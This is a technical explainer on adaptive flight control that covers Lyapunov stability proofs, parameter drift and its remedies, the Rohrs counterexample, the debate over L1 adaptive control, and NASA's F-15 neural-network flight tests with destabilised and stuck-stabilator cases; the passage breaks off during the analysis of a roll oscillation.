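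The leftover ε weakens the conclusion. For a single state, the rate of change of V becomes −k₁·e² + e·ε, where k₁ is the ordinary feedback gain. This is certain to be negative only when the error is larger than ε/k₁. If ε is at most 0.1 and k₁ is 2, V falls whenever the error exceeds 0.05, but below that V can rise again as the weights grow. Emami and colleagues conclude that the tracking error stays bounded, but acknowledge that the weights can drift indefinitely. Strictly, this calculation alone does not bound the error or the weights, because it does not limit the size of the weights.

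Leakage, a term that pulls the weights back, closes this gap. *Hybrid Adaptive Flight Control with Model Inversion Adaptation* uses it to prove that both the error and the weights of a single-layer network end up inside a fixed region and stay there, a property called uniform ultimate boundedness. The direct part of the paper's design uses the method behind NASA's F-15 network. The size of the region depends on how well the network can approximate the unknown dynamics and on how large the ideal weights are. Engineers know neither exactly, so they have to assume limits on both to calculate an error bound in degrees per second.

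The approximation also holds only over a limited range of states. A network that can represent the aircraft's behaviour up to an angle of attack of 20 degrees may be badly wrong at 40. To use the bound, designers must therefore show that the aircraft stays within the range where ε is small, including during the transient before the error settles.

### When the hidden layers also adapt

The proof's central cancellation works because an error in an output weight has a proportional effect on the network's output. If the weight is off by 3, its contribution is off by 3 times the signal it multiplies. An error in a hidden-layer weight generally doesn't have a proportional effect, because the effect passes through a nonlinear function before it reaches the output.

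Suppose the unknown term is tanh(v·x), with x = 1 and an ideal v of 3. If the current estimate of v is 0, extrapolating from the slope there gives an output error of 3, but the real error is about 1. If the estimate is 3 and the ideal value is 0, the same calculation gives an error of 0.03, but the real error is again about 1. An adaptation law based on the slope therefore cancels the wrong amount, and the remainder can make V increase. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* shows that when parameters enter nonlinearly, no adaptation law makes the usual quadratic V non-increasing. Solutions exist for functions that curve only one way, such as networks built from certain simple units, but they need more than gradient methods.

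A common approach approximates the hidden layers by a Taylor expansion, using the slope and treating the remainder as another disturbance. Emami and colleagues describe this option but mostly leave the hidden layers fixed, because adapting them considerably increases the size of the formulas and the computing load.

Researchers have since extended the method to deep networks. *Lyapunov-Based Deep Neural Networks for Adaptive Control of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (2024) derives laws that update a deep network's weights in real time, without prior training, to control a plant subject to random noise. It proves a bound on the tracking error that holds with a stated probability. *System Identification and Control Using Lyapunov-Based Deep Neural Networks without Persistent Excitation* (2025) combines a Taylor expansion with stored data, leakage and projection, which keeps the weights within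 a preset limit. *LyLA-Therm* (2025) adds randomness to the weight updates so that the controller explores, and proves a probabilistic bound on both the tracking error and the weight errors. *Lyapunov-based Adaptive Transformer (LyAT) for Control of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (2025) applies the approach to the transformer, the type of network behind large language models.

These results partly answer a question that *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* listed as open in 2021. The paper described a deep network trained thoroughly on a plant that later changes in an unanticipated way, and it called for guarantees of boundedness, convergence and optimality. The newer theorems establish boundedness for the types of plant they cover, but they do not show that the tracking error goes to zero.

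### The assumptions

The one-state proof assumes that the plant has one state and that a is constant. The argument still holds after a single sudden change, such as damage. If damage moved the ideal gain in the worked example from 3 to 8, V would jump from 0.09 to 0.68 and then start falling again. But a parameter that keeps changing keeps adding to V, so the proof no longer shows that the error goes to zero.

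The designer must also know which way the control acts. If the plant is dx/dt = a·x + b·u, the adaptation law needs the sign of b, and with the wrong sign every correction makes the error worse. The sign is usually safe to assume for an aircraft, but at high speed a flexible wing can twist so much that its ailerons roll the aircraft the wrong way. An indirect controller divides by its estimate of b, and Lavretsky points out that an estimate that starts with the wrong sign may pass through zero on its way to the correct value, where the command becomes infinite.

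The University of Illinois course notes *Adaptive Control* report that the control theorist A. Stephen Morse conjectured in 1983 that no controller could stabilise such a plant unless the sign of b was known, and that Roger Nussbaum disproved this the same year. Nussbaum's method tries both directions with increasing force until one works, so it is a poor choice for an aircraft carrying people.

The adaptation law uses x and e directly, so the proof assumes sensors measure every state. If they measure only some, designers need to know more about the plant in advance, typically the number of its states and how directly the control affects the output. The standard designs also require that the plant does not first respond in the wrong direction. Altitude does not meet this requirement when a tail control raises the nose, because the downward force on the tail first makes the whole aircraft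 sink slightly.

Delay prevents the cancellation. If the tail responds to a command from a tenth of a second ago, the error equation contains the old value of x while the adaptation law uses the new one, so the two terms no longer match. Actuator lag and structural bending have a similar effect.

The proof also assumes that the actuator can deliver whatever the controller commands. In the worked example, the magnitude of u reaches about 2.5. If the actuator were limited to a magnitude of 1, x would rise above 1 while the gain was still adjusting, and no controller could then bring it back. With a correction for saturation like the one in Dydek and colleagues' X-15 controller, the guarantee holds from any starting point only if the plant is stable without control. For an unstable plant, it holds only within a limited region.

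### Transients and margins

Even when every assumption holds, the proof says nothing about how long the error takes to disappear, and its limit on how large the error can grow depends on the unknown k*. It also works for every positive adaptation gain g. Repeating the worked example with three values of g gives very different behaviour:

| Adaptation gain g | Largest value of x | Final gain k | Delay that the final gain tolerates |
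|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 0.60 s |
| 10 | 1.05 | 4.3 | 0.32 s |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 32.6 | 0.05 s |

The last column assumes that k stays fixed at its final value. The same theorem covers all three controllers. With slow adaptation, x grows to ten times its starting value before the controller brings it back down, which in an aircraft could mean structural failure. Fast adaptation removes the transient but leaves a gain so high that a delay of 0.05 seconds would make the loop unstable, whereas the ideal gain of 3 tolerates a delay of 0.44 seconds.

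Fast adaptation also makes the response oscillate. Near the ideal gain, with a constant command r, the damping ratio of the one-state system is aₘ/(2r√g). With g = 10, it is 0.32 for a command of 1 and 0.16 for a command of 2. Lindorff and Carroll describe the same effect in early Lyapunov designs. Unlike designs based on the MIT rule, these could never become unstable, but their response to a step in the command still became less well damped as the step grew.

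Designers therefore have to choose g by other means. Nguyen notes that raising it improves tracking but reduces robustness, and that stronger leakage has the opposite effects. Hovakimyan, in *L1 Adaptive Control*, reports that engineers find the best rate of adaptation largely through expensive Monte Carlo runs, which simulate many flights under randomly varied conditions. Her slides attribute the question "How fast to adapt to be robust?" to Boeing. Hovakimyan helped develop a rival method, so she has a reason to stress this one's weaknesses, but the table supports her complaint.

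## Why can a controller with a stability proof still fail?

Ordinary flight breaks the assumptions of the stability proof because sensors are noisy, actuators lag, and gusts push on the airframe. These conditions can make the controller keep raising its gains when it has nothing to learn, until a previously harmless lag makes the loop unstable. Engineers have several remedies, but each weakens the guarantee or reduces performance somewhat.

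### Parameter drift

The one-state controller from the proof can fail without the aircraft doing anything. Suppose the command is zero, the reference model stays at zero, and the aircraft is flying steadily. The sensor reports y, which is the true state plus some noise. The computer uses y both as the state and as the tracking error, so the adaptation law dk/dt = g·e·x becomes

dk/dt = g·y²

The gain changes at a rate of g times the square of the signal, which is never negative, so the gain can only rise. With g = 10 and a mean-square signal of 0.01, it rises by about 0.1 per second, or 360 per hour. The ideal gain is 3. In less than five minutes the gain passes 31, and a delay of 0.05 seconds is then enough to make the loop unstable. After an hour, a delay of 4 milliseconds would be enough.

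Engineers call this parameter drift. The Lyapunov function does not prevent it, because noise adds a term to dV/dt that averages about 0.01·(k − k*). Once the gain k exceeds its ideal value k*, this term is positive and V can grow. A tester watching the aircraft would see good tracking until the loop started to oscillate.

### Leakage and bursting

Leakage adds a term that pulls the gain back:

dk/dt = g·y² − s·k

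The gain now settles where the two terms balance, at 0.1/s in this example. With s = 0.01 it stays near 10, which is higher than necessary but tolerates a delay of 0.15 seconds. With s = 0.2 it settles at 0.5, which is too low because the aircraft is unstable on its own and needs a gain above 1.

The result is bursting, a cycle that begins while the aircraft's motion is small. Leakage lowers the gain below 1, and the aircraft begins to diverge. The growing error raises the gain again, the motion dies down, and the cycle repeats. Holding the gain at 1 on average requires a mean-square signal of 0.02, twice what the noise supplies. The aircraft's own motion must supply the other half, so an error about as large as the noise persists.

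The designer could make the leakage pull the gain towards a preflight estimate of 3 instead of zero. With s = 0.2, the gain would then settle at 3.5. But if damage raised the ideal gain to 8, the aircraft would need a gain above 6 to be stable, and the leakage would still pull the gain towards 3.

Another version, called e-modification, multiplies the leakage by the size of the tracking error, so while tracking is good, the controller loses little of what it has learned. Hovakimyan, Cao and colleagues (2011) say in *L1 Adaptive Control for Safety-Critical Systems* that such modifications address drift but do not directly limit how fast the controller reacts.

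### Dead zones and projection

A dead zone switches adaptation off while the error is below a threshold. The threshold has to exceed the noise, but noise seldom has a firm upper limit. In the example, the noise has a typical size of 0.1. If it follows a bell curve and the designer sets the threshold at 0.3, occasional peaks still exceed the threshold and raise the gain by about 10 an hour. A higher threshold would reduce the drift further, but the controller would then not adapt to larger real errors. Emami and colleagues list weight decay and new dead zones among the refinements that NASA made to the F-15's network.

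Projection puts hard limits on each parameter. The adaptation law works as usual inside the limits, but at a limit the computer discards any change that would take the parameter past it. Suppose the designer is confident that the ideal gain lies between 2 and 5. Noise would still push the gain from 3 to 5 in about 20 seconds, but the gain would stop at 5, where the loop tolerates a delay of 0.28 seconds.

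The original proof still holds under projection as long as the ideal gain lies within the limits, because discarding an outward change can only make V fall faster. Projection also gives testers a finite range of gains to examine. However, limits of 2 and 5 would prevent the controller from reaching the gain above 6 that the damaged aircraft needs. Designers therefore have to decide in advance how much damage the controller should handle, even though adaptation was partly meant to avoid that decision.

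### A bound instead of zero

When a disturbance persists, the modified laws guarantee only an eventual bound on the error, as in the neural-network proof with leakage. For the one-state controller with leakage towards zero, a disturbance no larger than D in the equation for dx/dt, and s no larger than aₘ, the Lyapunov argument gives

e² ≤ D²/(aₘ·s) + k*²/g

once the transient has passed. With aₘ = 2, k* = 3, g = 10, s = 0.2 and D = 0.1, the error ends up below 0.96. This is a very loose limit, nearly as large as the starting error of 1 in the original example. It also covers a controller whose leakage is strong enough to cause bursting, so the theorem counts bursts as acceptable behaviour.

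Raising g tightens the theoretical bound but also reduces the controller's tolerance of delay. The formula doesn't show this reduction because it has no term for actuator lag.

### The Rohrs counterexample

*Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1982) is the best-known demonstration of these failures. Other researchers pointed out errors in its simulations, and a version from April 1983 corrected them. The journal version, *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1985), kept the central result.

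The designer in the example believes that the plant is

dy/dt = −y + 2u

and wants it to follow the reference model dyₘ/dt = −3yₘ + 3r. The controller has two adjustable gains, one on the measured output and one on the command. The real plant also has a fast, heavily damped lag between the controller and the rest of the system:

z″ + 30z′ + 229z = 229u, with dy/dt = −y + 2z

For slow commands, this lag amounts to a delay of about 0.13 seconds, which would hardly affect a fixed controller. The feedback gain starts at a magnitude of 0.65, and the loop with fixed gains stays stable up to about 17, a gain margin of 28 decibels. In the designer's simplified model, the loop stays stable however large the gain becomes.

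Rohrs and colleagues then ran the adaptive controller with several commands and disturbances:

| Command | Disturbance added to the measured output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | None | No instability seen |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | Slow drift, then unstable |
| 0 | 3 (constant) | Slow drift, then unstable |

The adaptation law multiplies a signal by the error and accumulates the product. If the signal and the error both contain a sine wave of the same frequency, the product generally has a non-zero average, and the total grows as long as the waves last. Rohrs and colleagues call this an infinite-gain operator because a small, steady input eventually produces an arbitrarily large output.

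That growth leads to instability in two ways. At 16.1 radians per second, about 2.6 cycles a second, the plant responds half a cycle late, so the controller's correction reinforces the oscillation. The loop can then become unstable while the gains are still well inside the range that would be safe if they were fixed. At other frequencies, the feedback gain drifts until it is too high for the neglected lag. The output looks settled for a long time before this happens.

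Making the disturbance smaller only postpones the failure. Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance remaining in the output. The y² term in the one-state drift equation gives the same scaling, so halving the noise cuts the drift rate to a quarter.

The 1983 version concluded that the existing algorithms could not be "serious practical alternatives" to other control methods. The 1985 version softened this conclusion, accepting adaptive control where engineers could guarantee stability by other means, such as switching to a known stable backup controller.

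### The replies to Rohrs

In a reply printed directly after the 1985 paper, the control theorist Karl Johan Åström agreed that the simulated systems failed but blamed poor excitation. A constant command cannot identify two gains, so the disturbance could push them along a curve of equally good combinations until they became too large. A strong command at a low enough frequency would have identified both.

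In the one-state example, if the pilot holds a command of 1 instead of 0, the same noise that drove the gain up without limit moves the gain's average resting point only from 3 to about 3.02. Any further rise would make the aircraft lag behind the model, and that error would bring the gain back down.

But pilots spend long periods commanding little change, which can leave excitation weak. Åström suggested that the controller could monitor the excitation, then add small test movements or stop adapting when it was too weak. He summed this up as "don't fit a model to bad data". Rohrs and colleagues had already argued that excitation would not solve every problem. It has to be mostly at low frequencies, because the high-frequency commands that destabilised their system would also count as excitation by the usual measure. Even a well-excited system might tolerate only an extremely small disturbance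 or modelling error.

Hovakimyan and colleagues consider the original explanation of the simulations incomplete, but they accept what they see as its key point, that the algorithms of the time could not limit the range of frequencies over which the loop acted.

### Why fast adaptation reduces tolerance of delay

The time-delay margin is the extra delay that brings a loop to the edge of instability. For a fixed linear controller, engineers can calculate it by dividing the phase margin, in radians, by the frequency at which the loop's gain falls to one. For an adaptive controller, they usually increase the delay in a simulation until the aircraft becomes unstable, so they know the margin only for the manoeuvres they simulated.

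Hovakimyan and colleagues use a case simple enough to calculate. The plant is dx/dt = −x + u + σ, where σ is an unknown disturbance. The controller estimates σ from the tracking error and subtracts the estimate from its command. This makes it a linear controller, whose margins follow from ordinary theory:

| Adaptation gain g | Phase margin | Time-delay margin | Time-delay margin with an L1 filter |
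|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18° | 0.10 s | 1.41 s |
| 100 | 5.7° | 0.010 s | 1.55 s |
| 1,000 | 1.8° | 0.001 s | 1.57 s |

Without the filter, the delay margin is close to 1/g seconds. Raising g a hundredfold makes the loop react about ten times as fast and cuts its phase margin to a tenth, so it tolerates only a hundredth as much delay. Real aircraft always have some delay from sensors, computers and actuators, and filters add more, as they did on the X-15. When adaptation is fast, these delays can use up the entire delay margin.

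### L1 adaptive control

The last column of the table comes from L1 adaptive control, which Hovakimyan, Cao and others developed to allow fast adaptation without this loss of margin. In this controller, a predictor simulates the aircraft using the current parameter estimates. An adaptation law quickly corrects the estimates using the difference between the predicted and measured responses. A low-pass filter then removes fast changes from the resulting command before it reaches the actuators.

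The predictor makes the filter possible. In the standard design, the tracking-error equation depends on the command, so filtering the command prevents the cancellation the proof needs. The predictor receives the same filtered command as the aircraft, so subtracting one's equation from the other's removes the command and preserves the cancellation.

The method takes its name from the L1 norm, which is the largest factor by which a system can magnify the peak of its input. The designer has to choose the filter so that

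‖H·(1 − C)‖ · θₘₐₓ < 1

where H is the desired response of the aircraft, C is the filter and θₘₐₓ is the largest uncertainty the controller must handle. The factor 1 − C represents the fast part of the uncertainty, which the filter prevents the controller from cancelling. The condition ensures that this leftover part cannot destabilise the loop.

If it holds, the aircraft stays close to a reference system that cancels only the slow part of the uncertainty. The gap is proportional to 1/√g, so a hundredfold increase in g makes it ten times smaller. The group's *Q&A regarding L1 adaptive control* describes the main contribution as arbitrarily fast adaptation with a time-delay margin that stays away from zero.

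The designer must still trade performance against robustness, but now does so when choosing the filter. In the one-state example, where θ is the ideal gain, a filter that allows for values of θ up to 3 must pass frequencies up to about 2.4 radians per second. With very fast adaptation, the undamaged aircraft then tolerates a delay of 0.22 seconds. To allow for the damage that raises θ to 8, the filter must pass frequencies up to about 11 radians per second, which cuts the tolerance to 0.12 seconds.

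In 2010, NASA flew an L1 controller on a 5.5 per cent scale model of a transport aircraft. The model had a wingspan of about 2 metres. According to Hovakimyan's slides, the engineers designed the controller for a single flight condition and used no gain schedule or conventional controller alongside it. The aircraft tended to roll off sharply at angles of attack between 13 and 15 degrees. The pilot failed in all three attempts to hold 18 degrees with the stick connected directly to the control surfaces, but held that angle repeatedly with the L1 controller.

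The team also reduced the aircraft's stability artificially and asked the pilot to land from an offset approach. On the Cooper-Harper scale, where 1 is best and 10 means uncontrollable, the L1 controller improved the neutrally stable aircraft's rating from 10 to 5. The unstable version rated 7. In another test, with a 125 per cent degradation of pitch stability and roll damping, the pilot called "knock it off". When an engineer switched off the simulated fault, the aircraft recovered at once under the same controller.

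These are good results for one fixed design over such a wide range. But the slides compare the controller with direct stick control, which has no feedback, so they do not show how much of the improvement came from adaptation.

### The dispute over L1

Ortega and Panteley (2014), in *Adaptation is Unnecessary in L1–"Adaptive" Control*, argue that none of it needs to. They prove that the L1 command is identical to the output of a fixed proportional-integral (PI) controller, which responds to the error and to its accumulated total, plus an extra term from the adaptation. For the one-state aircraft with a zero command, it works out as

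u = −c·x − 2c·∫x dt + (extra term)

where c is the bandwidth of the filter. Neither c nor 2c depends on the unknown a. If the system's motions stay bounded, the disturbance that adaptation feeds into the PI controller fades to zero. And if the PI controller alone would not stabilise the aircraft, adding adaptation will not guarantee bounded motion either.

The paper suggests that L1 control has worked in practice because PI controllers are robust and cancel constant disturbances. The L1 condition is much stricter than the PI controller needs. In the one-state example, the PI controller is stable for any c above 1, while the L1 condition requires 2.4.

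Another objection is that the published performance bounds assume the predictor starts in exactly the same state as the aircraft, which noisy sensors cannot ensure. Hovakimyan states in her slides that a mismatch only adds terms that decay exponentially. Ortega and Panteley answer that even a decaying disturbance can destabilise some otherwise stable nonlinear systems.

In *L1-Adaptive Control: Stability, Robustness, and Interpretations*, Ioannou, Annaswamy, Narendra and colleagues (2014) compared L1 adaptive control with the standard design for a simple plant. They concluded that the L1 filter worsens the bounds on both performance and stability margin, and warned that very high adaptation gains can cause numerical instability and make the controller less robust to unmodelled dynamics.

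Hovakimyan's group at the University of Illinois called this paper's theoretical claims "plainly wrong", said that Ortega and Panteley had made similar errors in an earlier article, and posted rebuttals to both. But as Ortega and Panteley point out, Hovakimyan and three co-authors had written in 2011 that L1 controllers "approximate an implementable non-adaptive linear controller", though they maintained that the two architectures were fundamentally different.

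Results for the simple plant in the table give some support to each side. With very fast adaptation and a filter of 1 radian per second, the L1 controller tolerates a delay of 1.57 seconds and lets through half of a disturbance at the filter's frequency. A standard adaptive controller slowed down to tolerate the same delay would let through about 97 per cent. The filtered design is clearly better in this case, which favours Hovakimyan's group, although Ioannou and colleagues were comparing provable bounds. But the filtered design does better because it behaves almost exactly like a PI controller, which supports Ortega and Panteley.

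Their theorem is limited too, because it assumes that the designer knows how strongly the control surfaces act, and losing part of the tail changes that. Hussain, in *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, defends adaptation more generally, arguing that it lets a controller learn the uncertainties whenever the effect of unmodelled dynamics is small. A direct test for L1 control would be to fly the equivalent PI controller on the same damaged aircraft. If it did as well, engineers would have good reason to prefer it, because they can already calculate its margins.

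### NASA's optimal control modification

Nguyen, in *Robust Optimal Adaptive Control Method with Large Adaptive Gain*, keeps the standard structure and changes the adaptation law. He treats adaptation as an optimisation problem, minimising the squared tracking error over time, and the solution contains a new damping term. For the one-state controller the law becomes

dk/dt = g·(e·x − (ν/aₘ)·x²·k)

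where ν sets the amount of damping. The term resembles leakage, but its strength depends on x². It acts strongly when the signals are large, which is when fast adaptation is most likely to cause oscillation, and it disappears when the aircraft is quiet. The controller therefore does not forget what it has learned in calm air.

The modification also keeps noise from raising the gain indefinitely. At rest, the law reduces to dk/dt = g·y²·(1 − ν·k/aₘ), so the gain stops rising at aₘ/ν however strong the noise is. With aₘ = 2 and ν = 0.1, the limit is 20.

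Nguyen tested the method in a simulation of a twin-engine transport that had lost 28 per cent of its left wing. He raised each controller's adaptation gain as far as numerical stability allowed, which was 60 for the standard law, 800 for e-modification, and 2,580 for the new law with ν = 0.1. During a series of pitch commands, the damaged aircraft's roll rate peaked at 20 degrees per second without adaptation, about 10 with the standard law or e-modification, and about 4 with the new law.

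He also measured the time-delay margin by adding delay until the simulation was on the verge of instability. The margin grew as ν increased, but tracking got worse. He made these measurements with an adaptation gain of 60, while the best tracking came with a gain of 2,580, so the results do not show that a single setting provides both a large margin and the best tracking.

The stability proof also assumes that the uncertainty has a fixed maximum size. An unstable aircraft can violate this assumption, because the effect of the unknown a grows with x. In the one-state example after damage, the gain has to exceed 6. With a zero command and ν = 1, the value Nguyen's derivation treats as optimal, the gain cannot exceed 2 and the aircraft diverges. With ν = 0.1, the controller can reach the required gain, so the designer again has to know roughly how bad the damage might be before choosing ν.

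## What happened when NASA let a neural network learn in flight?

When engineers made NASA's modified F-15 less stable, a neural network learning in flight restored most of the lost stability margin, although its weights kept changing. When they jammed half of the aircraft's tail, the network improved the response in pitch, but one of the two pilots experienced oscillations in roll. A redesigned network did better in 2008, and NASA then moved to much simpler adaptive controllers on an F/A-18.

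The F-15 flights were part of the Intelligent Flight Control System programme, which NASA and Boeing ran from 1999 to 2009. The aircraft was an early F-15B with two canards, small movable surfaces ahead of the wing. According to Bomben, Smolka and colleagues in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, the controller's adaptation was meant to improve the aircraft's handling with a simulated failure by one full level on the Cooper-Harper scale. Ratings of 1 to 3 are Level 1, the best, 4 to 6 are Level 2, and 7 to 9 are Level 3.

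### Generation 1

Generation 1 used indirect adaptation. Its controller needed the aircraft's stability and control derivatives, such as the pitch acceleration that one degree of tail movement produces. According to Tech Briefs, engineers trained a network before flight to store the values from wind-tunnel tests. On the earliest flights, the network received live data, but engineers only recorded its output. They then connected it to a controller that used the network's values to recalculate its gains in flight. By April 1999, this combination had flown at subsonic and supersonic speeds and achieved Level 1 handling.

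The network had stopped learning before take-off, so it served as a compact store of aerodynamic data. Its success was evidence that a controller could safely use a network's output, but it gave engineers little information about learning in flight.

In 2003 the F-15 flew with a neural network that corrected the stored values during flight. Emami and colleagues report that closed-loop simulations of this system looked promising, but that the controller did not use the corrections in flight. Such a test can show whether the network's estimates are accurate, but not what happens when the controller uses them and an error changes the aircraft's motion, which then becomes the network's next training data.

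### The Generation 2 controller

Generation 2 combined a reference model, dynamic inversion, an error-feedback controller and a neural network. The network learned directly from the tracking error, and from 2006 its output helped move the control surfaces.

The reference model turned the pilot's stick movement into a desired response. The pitch model was the second-order equation described earlier. The roll model was a simple lag:

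τ·dp/dt + p = K·s

where s is the stick position, p is the desired roll rate, K sets how much roll rate the pilot gets and τ sets how quickly it builds up.

Dynamic inversion then worked out which surface positions should produce that response. The computer held a simplified model of the aircraft, dx/dt = A·x + B·u, and solved it backwards:

u = B⁻¹·(desired acceleration − A·x)

For example, suppose the aircraft is pitching up at 5 degrees per second, its natural damping slows this by 10 degrees per second squared, and each degree of tail movement adds 4. To accelerate the nose upward at 10 degrees per second squared, the computer moves the tail by (10 + 10)/4, or 5 degrees. If half the tail has jammed, the same command produces only half the force, which is just enough to cancel the damping, so the pitch rate stays at 5 degrees per second.

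The error-feedback controller corrected for such mistakes in the usual way, using the error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. The network added a correction when the errors became too large for this fixed controller to handle.

NASA's Ames Research Center had developed the network as a "sigma-pi" design, which multiplies inputs together as well as adding them. This design needs eight weights for three inputs and 64 for six. The F-15 team left out the multiplications, which made the network easier to analyse and quicker to learn. The result was the weighted sum described earlier, with 23 weights across separate networks for pitch, roll and yaw.

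Burken, Hanson and colleagues, in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, give the learning rule, which the computer applied every 0.0125 seconds, as

dW/dt = −G·(Z·x + L·|Z|·W)

where W is a weight, x is the input it multiplies and G is the adaptation gain. Z is the learning signal, a mixture of the same errors that the feedback controller used. The term containing L is leakage of the e-modification type. Larson, Burken and colleagues, in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, cite a Lyapunov proof that the tracking error and the weights of this design stay bounded.

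The team limited the size of each weight and gave each input to the learning rule a dead zone. To set the dead zones, engineers flew moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator with no failures, recorded the errors and multiplied them by 1.2, so that a healthy aircraft would seldom trigger learning. The network ran on a single research computer with no backup, so safety monitors in the main flight computers restricted its commands.

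### The destabilised aircraft

The F-15's computers normally moved the canards in response to the angle of attack, which made the aircraft neutrally stable. To simulate damage, engineers multiplied this response by a number called the canard multiplier. A value of 1 left the aircraft unchanged, 0 stopped the canards from responding, and a negative value moved them the wrong way.

The 2006 flights tested multipliers as low as −0.5, which turned out to be a mild failure. Bosworth notes in *F-15 IFCS* that the real aircraft was more stable than the aerodynamic model had predicted. In close formation, Pilot A's rating for fine tracking went from 2 on the healthy aircraft to 3 with the failure, and back to 2 with the network on. Pilot B's went from 1.5 to 4 and then to 2. While tracking a target through a 3 g turn, however, Pilot B found that the network slightly improved pitch but made roll worse.

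Engineers then changed the software to allow larger failures. Bosworth measured the resulting stability margins in flight. The table gives the sizes of the gain margins and adds the time-delay margin of each loop, calculated from his figures:

| Canard multiplier | Network | Gain margin | Phase margin | Delay tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Off | 5.3 dB | 47.3° | 0.24 s |
| −0.5 | On | 6.3 dB | 47.1° | 0.21 s |
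| −1.0 | Off | 3.1 dB | 41.3° | 0.24 s |
| −1.0 | On | 6.5 dB | 47.3° | 0.20 s |
| −1.25 | Off | 2.5 dB | 27.6° | 0.21 s |
| −1.25 | On | 4.6 dB | 41.3° | 0.22 s |
| −1.5 | Off | 1.7 dB | 17.4° | 0.15 s |
| −1.5 | On | 5.0 dB | 46.3° | 0.21 s |
| −1.75 | Off | 0.6 dB | 12.4° | 0.12 s |

Like the unstable one-state aircraft in the stability proof, the destabilised F-15 needed a minimum gain, so the gain margin in the table is how far the gain could fall before the loop became unstable. At a multiplier of −1.5, that margin was 18 per cent without the network and 44 per cent with it. At −1.75, the aircraft was only just stable without the network, and by the time of the report nobody had flown that setting with the network on.

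This is the programme's best evidence for learning in flight. The network had no prior information about the canards, yet it restored the phase margin to almost its value with a much milder failure. But it did this by raising the loop gain, which also raised the frequency at which the loop acted. The calculated delay tolerance therefore improved less than the phase margin, and it fell slightly with the two mildest failures.

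The F-15 could not inject test signals into its own control surfaces, so pilots moved the stick back and forth at steadily rising frequency. Bosworth then reconstructed the measurements he needed by combining the aircraft's measured response with a mathematical model of the controller, using the averaged weights mentioned earlier. As a check, he reconstructed the response to the stick in the same way, and the result closely matched a direct measurement.

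The network also brought the aircraft's response closer to the reference model, though not within the range where pilots cannot notice a difference.

### Weights that did not settle

Before each measurement, the pilots flew a series of manoeuvres that also trained the network: sharp taps on the controls, pitch and bank captures, full rolls and turns of up to 4 g. If the network had converged, more manoeuvres of the same kind would no longer have changed the weights. The weight on the pitch-rate error changed in proportion to the size of the failure, as the engineers had hoped. But with larger failures, the weights on the accumulated error and the angle of attack showed no clear sign of settling.

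The pilot repeated the frequency sweep at a multiplier of −1.5 without resetting the network. The weights moved further, the weight on the main pitch command reached its limit, and the loop gain rose again. The aircraft followed the reference model more closely, but it could tolerate less additional gain, and a resonance began to appear at about 15 radians per second (2.4 Hz). Bosworth warned that if the gain kept rising, it could eventually excite vibrations in the aircraft's structure.

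The fast part of the sweep caused much of this learning. No aircraft can follow the stick at such high frequencies, so there is always an error. The learning rule responds to that error even though a higher gain cannot remove it. Pilots would not normally fly a sweep, but Bosworth points out that an abrupt reaction to a failure, a collision-avoidance manoeuvre or a gust might have a similar effect.

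The learning rule had no measurement of the stability margin, so improving the tracking could reduce the margin, and the rule would respond only after this loss had produced oscillations. Bosworth suggested feeding an estimate of the margin into the adaptation, or relaxing the reference model so that the damaged aircraft had an easier target.

The boundedness proof allows this, since it does not require the weights to settle.

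### The stuck stabilator

The F-15's horizontal tail has two stabilators, one on each side, that move together to control pitch and in opposite directions to help control roll. To simulate a jam, software locked the left stabilator at trim, its position for level flight, or 2 or 4 degrees away from trim. At 4 degrees, the controller rebalanced the aircraft by moving the right stabilator 3 degrees further and each aileron by more than 5 degrees.

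Pulling the stick now produced only half the expected pitching force and also rolled the aircraft. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* that a pitch command could make the aircraft roll faster than it pitched.

Two pilots flew in formation beside an F-18 and tried to hold a precise position against its canopy. They gave these ratings for fine tracking:

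| Left stabilator | Pilot A, network off | Pilot A, network on | Pilot B, network off | Pilot B, network on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 2 | Not rated | 2 | Not rated |
| Stuck at trim | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| Stuck 2° from trim | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| Stuck 4° from trim | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

The ratings did not improve consistently. But with the stabilator stuck 2 degrees from trim, Pilot A said that the aircraft felt less sluggish and more like the healthy one. His description matches the data, in which the peak of the pitch response moved from about 2.1 to nearly 3 radians per second and the unwanted roll after a pitch command fell by about 30 per cent.

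Pilot B's ratings of 7 came from pilot-induced oscillation, in which a pilot's corrections are out of step with the aircraft's motion and sustain it. The 3 g tracking task also gave mixed results. With the stabilator stuck at trim, the network improved Pilot A's rating from 5 to 3 for first bringing the gunsight onto the target. Pilot B's ratings for fine tracking worsened with the network on when the stabilator was stuck 2 degrees from trim, going from 2.5 in pitch and 3 in roll to 6 in both.

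Bomben and colleagues also tried training the network with a few sharp pitch movements before the 3 g task. This improved Pilot A's rating for acquiring the target from 4 to 3 in the 4-degree case but worsened it from 3 to 5 in the 2-degree case.

The network's effect was hard to judge partly because the pilots were learning too. On his first flight with the stabilator stuck at trim, Pilot A rated fine tracking at 5 and said he had to be "very careful about stick inputs". A fault in a control channel ended that flight before he could try the network. When he later flew the same failure, still without the network, he rated it 3. Bomben and colleagues count the change from 5 on his first flight to 3 with the network on as a marked improvement, but he had already reached 3 through practice alone.

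The pilots had unconsciously begun to move the stick diagonally, which cancelled some of the unwanted roll. This left less for the network to improve. It may also have made learning harder, because when pitch and roll movements always occur together, neither can be identified as the cause of an error.

### The cause of the roll oscillation

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes recorded the network's weights at the end of each formation task, put them into a linear model of the aircraft as fixed values, then changed them one at a time. In both cases that Pilot B had rated 7, the model's roll response dropped sharply above 4 or 5 radians per second, unlike that of a normal aircraft.

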